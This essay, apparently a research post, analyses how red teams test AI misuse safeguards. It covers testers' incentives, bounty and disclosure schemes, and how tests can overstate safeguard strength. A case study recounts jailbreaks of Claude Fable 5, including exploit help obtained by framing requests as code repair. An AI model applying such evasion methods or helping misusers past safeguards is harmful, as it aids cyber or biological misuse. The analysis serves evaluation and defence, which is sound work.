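A developer could test whether equity affects reporting by planting known weaknesses in copies of its safeguards and timing how long red teamers with and without equity take to report them. Because the two groups would also differ in skill and knowledge, the developer could run the test twice, once on a retired model and once on a model whose release depends on the result. If the red teamers with equity became slower relative to the others only in the second test, equity would be a likely reason.

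### Salaries, contracts and access

An employee with no shares still depends on the developer for salary and promotion, and the manager who decides on the promotion may also be responsible for the launch. Contractors have a similar problem if they hope for more work. Suppose a testing firm makes $200,000 a year from one developer and believes a damaging report would raise its chance of losing next year's contract by 10 percentage points. The report would cost the firm an expected $20,000, as much as the red teamer with $1 million in equity loses.

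The hope of another contract can also make red teamers try harder if the developer drops weak performers, as Clymer and colleagues propose. The effect depends on who decides on renewals and what they want. People with no responsibility for the launch should make those decisions, and they should set the criteria before they see any results.

Some testers take no money from the developer but still depend on it for access. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. However, Scripps News reports that AI companies have given it access to models and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR called for evaluators with formal arrangements and commitments on access. A tester that relies on a developer's goodwill for access to the next model risks losing it by criticising the current one. A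 written promise of access for several years, whatever the tester finds, would reduce the pressure to hold back criticism.

Researchers who work from ordinary accounts are in an even weaker position. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during research in the public interest. It also describes a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI's staff made it easier to get into the company's access programmes. Some researchers may choose milder attacks because they are unsure how a company will react, which would make safeguards look stronger than they are. The authors drew these observations from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and they acknowledge that the sample is imperfect.

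### Secrecy and grading

Developers have good reason to require confidentiality, since a misuser could copy a published jailbreak before it is fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the terms of OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology bounties are much stricter than this reason justifies. Besides limiting publication, they say, the terms leave unclear whether participants may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. The two would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but let participants describe their work in general terms after a fix and notify governments and other affected developers.

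Strict secrecy also protects the developer's judgement from criticism. The company grades each submission, often by an unpublished rubric, and a successful universal jailbreak embarrasses the company. If it unfairly rejects a report, the red teamer may be unable to say so publicly.

Some companies may prefer not to receive reports. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that companies may stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits, since a written record of a risk could help someone prove negligence. This is one case, told by someone who wants the system to change, and xAI's safety team may simply have been too overworked to reply.

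The proposed remedy is a public rubric and a right of appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval and would have to include these decisions in published statistics.

Red teamers who are paid for success have the opposite bias. They gain from calling a narrow method universal or a vague answer useful, and a firm that sells safeguard testing may win more business when safeguards look weak. The two biases don't cancel out, so someone with nothing to gain has to read the answers. If a red teamer claims 8 useful answers out of 10 and the developer accepts 3, the true number is not necessarily 5 or 6.

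Overclaiming is easier to detect than stopping early or keeping quiet, which leave nothing to check. A red teamer who claims a jailbreak has to hand it over, and another person can try it. This is a good reason for a developer to accept the bias from success pay while trying to avoid the bias from equity.

### What insiders can do better

Employees have advantages as red teamers. They know how the layers of safeguards work together and which parts changed recently. They can start work on an unreleased model without waiting for a contract or a background check. Longpre and colleagues note that an outsider often can't tell whether the model itself refused, a filter caught the request, or the interface cut off the answer. An employee with access to the logs can find out which layer blocked an attempt and target it in the next one.

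Employees may also care a great deal about preventing a disaster, both for its own sake and because they would share the blame. A developer that excluded everyone with equity might lose some of its most knowledgeable and committed testers.

A developer can use both employees and outsiders without equity if it gives them different jobs. Employees can look for weaknesses while the safeguards are being built, and the outsiders can then produce the estimate on which the release decision is based. The developer can train its safeguards on everything the employees find, while keeping the outsiders' queries out of training as Clymer and colleagues require. If the employees hold back, the safeguards will be worse, but the outsiders may still find what the employees missed.

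An investor's employees fall somewhere between the two groups. If employees of a company with a large stake in a developer report a jailbreak as damaging as the one alleged against Fable 5, and other people can reproduce it, the flaw is real regardless of who found it. Their report would also show that the stake did not keep them quiet in this case.

This case doesn't show that such stakes are harmless. The public would see the same single report if the employees had found ten flaws and kept quiet about nine. The investor may also have other interests that favor reporting and outweigh its shares, such as protecting its own customers or selling a competing model. If the same employees had reported finding nothing, their result would deserve much less trust, because no one could check how hard they had tried.

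### Testers whom the developer does not choose

A developer that selects its own testers can end up with lenient ones, even without intending to. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies offer independent researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal safe harbour is a commitment not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing their findings. The technical safe harbour commits the company to try not to penalise those researchers' accounts, and to let them appeal if it does. To prevent favouritism, universities or non-profit organisations could decide who gets access.

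The proposal would also end a company's power to decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, which Meta and Anthropic reserved at the time. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal, although the final version describes the scope of that extension as somewhat unclear.

These promises would cover civil lawsuits but not criminal charges. They also depend on the researcher's conduct, which a company or court may judge only afterwards. Judging it afterwards works reasonably well for research on offensive text or copied images. It is riskier for biological weapons, since a misuser posing as a researcher will already have the answer by the time anyone investigates. For such subjects, a university's approval in advance seems much safer than an appeal after a ban.

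A technical safe harbour also changes what a test measures, because a researcher exempt from account bans has an easier task than a misuser. The results would need the same correction for lost accounts as Clymer and colleagues' main test.

More than two years after the proposal, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that researchers who look for harmful answers still break developers' usage policies, and that existing legal protections may not clearly apply to them. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes. Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, and can publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. But the channel pays nothing, so it attracts people who already have a jailbreak or have a reason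 other than money to look for one.

In 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute also supported public reporting, publishing advice on bounty and disclosure programmes for ways around safeguards. Professional Security reports that the advice drew partly on the institute's experience judging a public red-teaming contest. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies recommend a clearly defined scope, an internal review before launch, and reports that are easy to track and reproduce. They warn that sorting through reports can take a lot of work, and that a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. They leave open how public such programmes should be and what incentives they need to offer.

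Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and propose an independent clearing house. It would vet the people who submit jailbreaks, grade their reports by a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would have a limited period to fix the problem before the finder could publish. The clearing house would also pay rewards from a fund that developers contribute to, and publish how long each developer takes to fix its models.

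The plan follows an arrangement for software flaws in which the CERT Coordination Center in the United States has passed reports to the affected companies since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI into the same process. The tool is at an early stage and works only if developers choose to respond.

A clearing house would take grading away from the company with the most to lose. Several developers would fund it, so no single one could end its funding, though all of them would benefit from low severity grades. Its large collection of working jailbreaks would make it an attractive target for thieves. Because it would accept reports about released models, it could not help a developer decide whether to release a new one.

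Government institutes can test earlier, as the British and American ones did with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. The AI Security Institute says Anthropic and OpenAI have given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards for its evaluations. The institute needs developers' cooperation, though not their money. The law firm Burges Salmon describes the work as voluntary, so a developer could presumably stop taking part.

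### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive pledged to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) summarises their role as checking that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping assess whether models and training processes are aligned with their developers' intentions. Testing safeguards against misuse could come under the first task, but the summary doesn't mention it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give evaluators the same access, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

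Anthropic published its terms for independent evaluators in October. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists four requirements: expertise, independence, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. To count as independent, an evaluator must hold no shares in Anthropic and not depend on it financially or operationally. This is stricter than the equity rule in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, since it would also exclude a firm that relies on Anthropic for most of its income. Operational dependence is harder to define, because an evaluator can't do this work without access that Anthropic controls.

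In practice, the rights differ between evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None |
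| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic reports that Anthropic is worried about the design leaking, since evaluators may also work for other companies.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is the named evaluator whose field is closest to biological misuse, but it has the weakest right to publish. Anthropic says it will consider expanding that right after SecureBio finishes its current review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. SecureBio is reviewing a chapter rather than attacking the safeguards, but it could still ask who the red teamers were, how Anthropic paid them and whether they owned shares. Anthropic is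 also preparing an agreement with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, that covers adversarial testing.

Redactions limit what outsiders can learn even from an evaluator with strong rights. In November, METR published a report on the pace of AI development at Anthropic, which it had begun before the embedded scheme and independently of it. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's many redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others develop AI faster. A report on safeguards would raise a similar problem, since details of a weakness could help misusers. Under the embedded scheme, METR can at least say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

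The developers also still choose their evaluators, which CNA says has led experts to question how independent the reviews are. A law could change this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation on testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, among other measures. To deal with these conflicts of interest, such a law would need to let someone other than the developer select the evaluators. It would also need to protect the evaluators' access after a critical report, because under a voluntary scheme a developer can let the arrangement lapse when it dislikes the findings.

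## Time, money, access and information

A skilled and independent red team can still make safeguards look stronger than they are if it has less to work with than a misuser. Clymer and colleagues therefore let red teamers use anything a novice could use: the internet, other AI models, research papers, social media, black markets, websites for hiring people to do small tasks, and a cash budget. Red teamers must also have at least as much access to the AI model and its safeguards, and information about them, as a novice has. A developer can easily break this rule by accident, for example with a standard confidentiality clause.

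| Resource | What a novice has | How a test can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | More than two weeks, and possibly months of evenings | The contract ends after a few days |
| Cash | Less than $30,000 for the whole project | Red teamers earn a wage but have no money for expenses |
| The internet | Everything public, including papers and forums | Red teamers have to work on a locked-down computer |
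| Other AI models | Any public model, including downloadable ones without working refusals | Confidentiality rules stop red teamers from showing the questions to another company's model |
| Published jailbreaks | Whatever is online that day | The test ends before release, when nobody has posted a jailbreak for the new model |
| Paid helpers | Freelancers, who may not know what the work is for | The contract forbids subcontracting |
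| Descriptions of the safeguards | Anything the developer publishes | The developer publishes the description after the test |

Each red teamer needs a separate cash budget, because each evasion cost curve represents one misuser. If ten red teamers split $30,000 equally, each has $3,000 and can't buy a $5,000 jailbreak that a novice with $30,000 could afford. But the novice also has to pay for equipment and materials. If those cost $20,000, the novice has at most $10,000 left for evasion, so a red teamer who can spend the full $30,000 on evasion has more to spend on it than the novice would.

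Confidentiality is a harder problem, because the developer has good reason to keep dangerous questions away from freelancers and other companies. The developer could run downloadable models on its own computers for the red team, and hire a few vetted helpers on the same terms as the red teamers. Both cost money, but without them the red team has to do work itself that a novice misuser could delegate.

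Outside testers may also need more computing power than an ordinary customer gets. In *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024) call for minimum standards for testers' time, funding and computing power. They suggest that developers could lift the limits on how much testers can send to a model. They also suggest public funding, since testers who get these resources from the developer may become less independent of it.

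Information is the easiest resource to match to what real misusers have. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the layers of safeguards in general terms, and OpenAI keeps details that might help attackers in an internal report. Any misuser can read the public description, so a red team should have it before starting work. NIST advises developers to state what the red team doesn't know about the safeguards' design.

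### What a lawful test cannot match

NIST acknowledges that developers may be unable to simulate a misuser's time, resources or specialist help, and that a realistic imitation may be too dangerous or unethical. Safeguard tests mainly fail to reproduce a misuser's willingness to spend months on an attempt and use of false identities and illegal markets.

A developer can pay for months of work, but it usually wants to release the model sooner. Hiring more people only partly makes up for the shorter test. Five contractors who work for one month put in as many hours as one who works for five months, but all five may spend the first week learning the same things, and none of them can return to an idea after three months. The developer has to extrapolate from the shorter test or keep testing after release.

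False identities are a problem because a developer can only waive its own rules. NIST suggests waiving the terms of service and legal liability for red teamers, which would let them open several accounts. But the identity check in Clymer and colleagues' example is login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, and an AI company can't authorize its contractors to deceive a government agency.

In Clymer and colleagues' approach, the developer itself buys jailbreaks from illegal markets when a novice could afford them. This would nearly match what a novice can get, but it could fund criminals, and some purchases may be illegal. The developer could instead record sellers' offers and prices, but an advertisement doesn't show that a jailbreak works.

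### Counting bans as time

Clymer and colleagues let red teamers keep their accounts after a ban, and count each ban as the time a separate team needs to replace a banned account. That team only has to measure this time once for each version of the identity checks.

Suppose a red teamer spends 40 hours on evasion and would have lost six accounts. If the separate team finds that replacing an account takes 10 hours, the developer records 40 + 6 × 10 = 100 hours. If the red teamer got 20 useful answers, that is 5 hours per answer, compared with 2 if only the evasion time is counted.

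More than half of those 100 hours come from the correction, so the result depends heavily on the separate team. If experts judge that a stolen identity would cut the replacement time to 3 hours, the total falls to 58. No one has measured the 3-hour figure, and lawful testing can't check it.

The developer also has to decide which hours to count. If most of the 10 hours is spent waiting for approval, a novice could do laboratory work in the meantime, and the ban would delay the project by less than 10 hours. Replacing accounts may also cost money, which a measure of time alone leaves out. At $1,000 each, six accounts would use up at least a fifth of the novice's budget.

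A ban can also end a misuser's project. In Clymer and colleagues' example, staff report the worst cases to the authorities, so the police could arrest a novice after the third ban, before they can try again. A test that treats every ban as only a delay therefore overstates the risk, which is acceptable if the test is meant to be cautious.

Besides banning a suspicious account, OpenAI may monitor it more closely, block its requests more strictly, or cut off its access to advanced biology or cyber capabilities. If red teamers are exempt from these measures, their later requests will face weaker safeguards than a misuser's would, and adding time to account for bans won't correct for that.

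### Adjusting for patches

Tests of rapid patching need a similar correction, because a red teamer can get through the requests much faster than a novice would. Suppose a jailbreak takes 12 hours to find and stops working after the developer's nightly patch. A novice who can use three answers a day needs a new jailbreak every day, so 60 answers take 20 jailbreaks and 240 hours. A red teamer could get all 60 answers with the first jailbreak before the patch, and would record only 12 hours. If the developer patches after every third answer during the test, the red teamer also needs 240 hours.

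This correction is right only if the novice can use no more than three answers a day. But a novice who finds a jailbreak might ask every question they can foresee at once and save the answers. If they can foresee 30 of the 60, they need one jailbreak for those and ten for the rest, or 132 hours in all. Testers who patched after every third answer would still report 240 hours, nearly twice the time this novice needs, and so would overrate the safeguards.

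Clymer and colleagues advise setting the limit at the upper end, which would make it 30 in this example. The test would then record only 24 hours, far below the true figure. They also mention a more accurate option, varying the limit during the project, but experts would need to know much more about how a novice would work.

Strong safeguards make patching hard to evaluate, because red teamers find few jailbreaks to patch. Clymer and colleagues suggest editing each jailbreak to make several versions and giving each version to a different red teamer. Ten versions give the developer ten chances to see whether the patch works, but because they come from the same jailbreak, they provide less evidence than ten jailbreaks found separately.

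### Giving red teamers more than a novice has

Developers often give testers advantages that no novice would have, such as free accounts, freedom from bans or inside information. Much of OpenAI's internal testing of GPT-6 Astra used the company's safeguard policies and the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The four private organisations that tested Astra for jailbreaks had less access, but they could see which stage of the safeguards blocked a request. OpenAI believes this let them look for weak points far more systematically than ordinary users could.

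The UK AI Security Institute has had even more access. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given the institute unreleased safeguard prototypes, versions of models with some guardrails removed, and internal policy guidance on biological misuse. The institute could also read the chain of thought of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI switched off some protections during testing so that the institute could attack the others separately.

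Extra access and information help testers find faults sooner, so the developer can fix more of them before release. But the hours testers spend then no longer measure the effort a novice would need. If feedback on blocked requests cuts the search for a jailbreak from 40 hours to 8, then 8 hours is a safe lower limit on a novice's time but a poor estimate of it. Changes in access also make tests hard to compare. If testers needed 10 hours to break one model without feedback and 10 hours to break the next with feedback, the safeguards probably improved even though the times are the same.

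Extra access doesn't necessarily make up for a shortage of time, since the time that inside information saves probably varies by safeguard. A developer could roughly estimate this saving by giving only half of its testers feedback on blocked requests and comparing the two groups' times.

Developers should therefore run two tests and report them separately. In the first, red teamers would look for faults with as much access and information as the developer can safely give them. After the developer has fixed what it can, different red teamers would run the second test with a novice's resources, to measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. For the first test, the developer would report the faults found and how many it fixed. For the second, it would report the hours worked, the hours added for bans, the patching rule, the cash budget, and what the red teamers knew about the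 safeguards.

### The conditions that testers report

In their November 2026 review, Feffer and colleagues found that red-teaming exercises typically lasted between thirty minutes and two weeks. Even a two-week exercise is shorter than the shortest misuse attempt under Clymer and colleagues' definition. Two weeks of full-time work is about 80 hours, while a novice who spends three hours every evening for three months has about 270. The review covers many kinds of harm, including some that take much less time than building a weapon, so a short exercise isn't always a poor one.

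| Test | Reported time | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises in the review by Feffer and colleagues | 30 minutes to two weeks allowed | From ordinary chat windows to direct connections to AI agents |
| UK institute, biological misuse, earlier system | 10 minutes to success | Expert using a public attack |
| UK institute, biological misuse, system released six months later | More than 7 hours to success | Expert developing a new attack |
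| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty | 13 weeks allowed | One product, by invitation or application |
| Outside jailbreak testing of GPT-6 Astra | Not stated | Feedback on which stage blocked a request |
| Part of OpenAI's automated testing of GPT-6 Astra | About 200,000 chip-hours | Chain of thought and internal policies |

The UK AI Security Institute measured how long its experts took to succeed, while the review reports the time available. If an expert needs 7 hours to find a jailbreak, a one-day exercise might be long enough for that expert but far too short for others.

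Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts have since found a universal jailbreak for this newer model. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in tasks where the model acted over several turns. This confirms that stronger models still have such weaknesses, but without knowing how long the jailbreak took to find, we can't place the result on an evasion cost curve.

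Bounties can allow more time, though late entrants get less of it. According to VPN Central's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks*, testing was due to run from 28 April to 27 July 2026. Applications closed on 22 June, so someone who joined that day would have had five weeks. The bounty also covered only GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app, while a misuser could try each of OpenAI's products and pick the one with the weakest safeguards.

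OpenAI's account of the Astra tests gives more detail about access than about effort. OpenAI says that the four organisations combined human expertise with automated methods and had gained experience over several launches, but not how many people took part or how long they worked. A month of testing by ten people would provide much stronger evidence than a weekend of testing by two. SecureBio tested the biological safeguards with a set of requests instead of searching for jailbreaks. The safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, but this figure doesn't measure how much effort went into the testing.

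The 200,000 chip-hours for automated testing would cost $300,000 at $1.50 an hour, ten times a novice's entire budget, and that excludes the computing power that the attacking models used. Chip-hours can't be converted into hours of human effort, because the equivalent depends on how efficiently the attacking models search.

### A novice with an AI assistant

Clymer and colleagues set the $30,000 limit in May 2025. The amount may still be reasonable, but it buys more when AI can do work that a novice would once have had to pay someone to do. Suppose a project needs 300 hours of programming at $60 an hour, or $18,000. If an AI assistant can do the same work for $1,000, the novice has $17,000 more to spend on accounts, jailbreaks or equipment. A red team with $30,000 and no AI assistant could then buy much less than the novice it stands in for.

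AI can also replace some of the expertise that novices lack. The UK AI Security Institute found that models could write a detailed laboratory protocol in seconds, while a human expert would take several hours. In its study of non-experts, the odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with AI as with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes this as almost five times more likely, which overstates the increase in probability. If 20% of people with only the internet had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54%, or 2.7 times as high.

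It is less clear how much AI helps with laboratory work. Transformer also reports that internal studies at the institute found novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI help. The larger trial with mid-2025 models found no clear benefit, though its results were highly uncertain. Newer models may do better, so the trial is weak evidence about what a novice can do with AI in late 2026.

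Restricting one company's model doesn't remove this help. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that the leading downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, the institute published a test of whether AI coding agents can rebuild specialised biological tools from limited published information. If they can, keeping such tools away from novices will be harder.

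Help from other AI models has two opposite effects on the estimated risk from the developer's model. It makes a novice more likely to succeed without the developer's model, so less of the total risk counts as uplift from that model. But it can also help the novice get past the safeguards, which makes the developer's model more dangerous. Automated attacks can now produce universal jailbreaks even against some of the best-defended systems, so hours of human effort may no longer be a good measure of how hard the safeguards are to evade.

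A developer should give its red team the AI tools that a novice could afford at the time of the test, and enough money to use them heavily. The UK institute found in 2026 that AI agents solve harder tasks when evaluators let them use more computing power. A red teamer with a $20 monthly subscription could therefore achieve much less than a novice who spends $5,000 on the same assistant.

The developer should also check what $30,000 buys each time it tests a major new model. If a novice can now get help that used to cost $100,000, the developer can keep the cash limit but should give the red team that help too. Otherwise its safeguards could appear to improve only because the red team still had the resources of a 2025 novice.

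## What it shows when a red team finds nothing

When a red team finds nothing, the developer can still estimate an upper limit on how easy the safeguards are to evade. Suppose red teamers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of r per hour, and each hour of work is independent of the others. The chance that they find none in T hours is then e^(−rT). If they find none in 1,000 hours, the 95% upper limit on r is the rate at which they would have had only a 5% chance of finding none. Solving e^(−1,000r) = 0.05 gives an r of about 0.003, or 3 jailbreaks per 1,000 hours.

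| True rate of discovery | Chance that a 1,000-hour test finds nothing | Jailbreaks expected in 100,000 hours after release |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 1,000 hours | 5% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 37% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 90% | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 99% | 1 |

For a popular product, 100,000 hours is not much, since 10,000 people would reach it by spending ten hours each. If the true rate were one universal jailbreak per 10,000 hours, those people would be expected to find ten that the test had most likely missed.

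A null result is better at ruling out weak safeguards than at proving that strong ones are unbeatable. Suppose a developer thinks a red team is equally likely to succeed once per 500 hours of work or once per 10,000 hours. After 1,000 hours without a success, the chance that the lower rate is correct rises from 50% to about 87%. If the two equally likely possibilities are instead one success per 10,000 hours and safeguards that nobody can ever beat, the same result raises the chance that the safeguards are unbeatable only from 50% to about 52%.

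More testing lowers the upper limit, but slowly. To bring it down to one success per 10,000 hours, the red team would have to work for about 30,000 hours without a success. That would take 15 people a year of full-time work and cost $1.5 million at $50 an hour.

These figures also depend on the testers being as able and motivated as the people who attack the model later. If later attackers work twice as fast, the upper limit for them is 6 per 1,000 hours instead of 3. The limit also doubles if the testers spent half their hours on ideas that a colleague had already tried. The rate may also depend on how long each person works. If one person needs at least 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak, 100 people who work ten hours each will find nothing, while 25 people who work 40 hours each might find one.

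Participants in Anthropic's first classifier bounty found no universal jailbreak, but participants in its later public demonstration, which was probably of a more permissive system, did find one.

### The tests of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave a few vetted organisations a version with fewer safeguards, called Claude Mythos 5. The underlying model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Fable 5 had classifiers that passed risky cyber requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic wrote in the *System Card* (2026) for the two models that it expected these classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be perfect.

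Anthropic gave most testers a set of offensive tasks, such as writing ransomware or breaking into a target system. It chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would be due to the safeguards and not to a lack of ability.

The largest test was a bounty that Anthropic ran with Gray Swan. By 5 June, participants in its public part had made about 100,000 attempts. They found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two jailbreaks that each worked on a single, simpler task. Anthropic believes the attempts represent "on the order of 1,000 hours", which is only 36 seconds per attempt. The upper limit on the rate of universal jailbreaks depends on this estimate, and would be 10 per 1,000 hours if the real total was 300 hours, or 1 per 1,000 hours if it was 3,000.

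Those participants attacked Opus 4.8, which had safeguards similar to Fable 5's. A private part of the bounty used Fable 5 itself, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded. If each submission took 36 seconds, they would add up to only 20 hours of work, though they may well have taken longer. Participants had no direct programming access to automate their attacks, and couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic has continued the private part but now pays by the hour, partly to keep people engaged. This fits the idea that paying only for success motivates people less as safeguards improve.

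Several others also tested the safeguards before release.

| Tester | Reported effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two more days; still testing at release | Answers to single harmful cyber questions within hours; later, several steps of a malicious task at times, but not reliably a whole one |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting an earlier method, and about five on another technique | An exploit for a flaw in Firefox and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
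| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
| ALICE | Not stated | No task completed; inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
| An unnamed partner | 30 public jailbreaks | No answers to single harmful cyber requests |
| Anthropic's automated red teamer | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

The unnamed partner and the UK institute both tested the final safeguards with single requests. The partner tried public jailbreaks and none worked, while the institute's red teamers developed a new one within hours. If Anthropic had hired only the partner, it could have truthfully reported that tests with single requests found nothing, and readers would have thought the safeguards were stronger than they were.

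The institute warned that its results were interim, and that the time it took should not be used to compare Fable 5 with other models. It was still modifying its attack and thought the changes might make the attack work on long tasks. In SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, the security executive Etay Maor calls such safeguards "speed bumps rather than barricades", because people with enough time and motivation will probably find a way past them.

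### From release to recall

Shortly after the release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and posted screenshots. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that the hacker had got past the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers. It also said that some of the outputs came from another source and that the rest contained only general, public information. Anthropic's account is plausible, but the company was judging a claim against its own product.

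Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, produced the report that led to the recall. Its researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws by presenting the work as ordinary code repair. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called government officials about this on the evening of 11 June. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

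On 12 June, the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that testers had spent thousands of hours in total on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It described Amazon's method as a narrow jailbreak that revealed minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that governments would stop nearly all new releases in the industry if they recalled models over jailbreaks like this.

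Officials were more worried about what would come next. According to CyberScoop, they reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and had dismissed the finding as isolated instead of fixing it or pausing access. The government had some reason for concern, because only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's abilities, and a simple jailbreak within days of release made a more serious one seem more likely.

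Many outside experts thought the response was out of proportion. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that she found the technique simple but thought defenders need AI models to do this kind of repair work. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. Its organiser, Alex Stamos, said Amazon's findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models, according to *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026).

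Anthropic later tested this claim and found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. These are the company's own results, but other researchers with access to Amazon's report could repeat the tests.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Moussouris had written that the problem "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic did block the technique, but she was right that a fix would make the model less useful for legitimate work.

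In CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, the former trade official Christopher Padilla welcomes the decision but criticises the government for making policy case by case.

### Whether the red team failed

The red team had looked mainly for a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic still knew of none on 30 June. By then the public had used the model for only about three days, so this is weak evidence about how long the safeguards would last. But Amazon's report described a much narrower jailbreak, so it didn't contradict the red team's result. The government was judging the broader question of whether the model was safe to leave on the market once someone had got past any of its safeguards.

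The tests had nevertheless found signs of the same weakness before release. ALICE had noticed inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, and the UK institute had needed only hours to get answers about finding software flaws. Anthropic published both results, but wrote in its summary that breaking the safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That described the search for a universal jailbreak reasonably well, but not how easily someone might get a borderline answer. An official who had read only the summary could well have been alarmed by Amazon's report.

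The company and the government also had no agreed list of outputs that would count as a failure. Anthropic published its own list after Fable 5 returned. It rates repairing simple flaws as harmless, finding flaws that other models can find as low risk, and writing exploits as high risk. The classifiers are supposed to block exploit writing, and they also block many of the low-risk requests as a precaution. Most of what Amazon reported seems to fit the harmless and low-risk categories, but the exploit demonstration is harder to place there, even though weaker models could write the exploit too.

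In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which it designed to allow some vulnerability discovery. Some of what the government treated as a security failure in June may therefore now be permitted.

I think the red team answered the question it was asked, and Anthropic's summary made that answer sound broader than it was. The company could have avoided this by reporting separate results for different levels of success. Its testers needed a few hours to get answers to single questions and several days to complete a serious task, and they found no universal jailbreak. These results come from different testers and slightly different systems, but the government would have learned much more from them than from the null result alone.

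### Training on the red team's attempts

A red team can also find nothing because the developer has trained the safeguards to stop that particular team. Suppose ten methods beat a set of safeguards, and an outsider finds each of them at a rate of 1 per 1,000 hours. The outsider then needs an average of 100 hours to find one. The red team's members have similar habits and would only ever think of six of the ten. The team finds each of those six at the same rate as the outsider, so it needs an average of about 167 hours.

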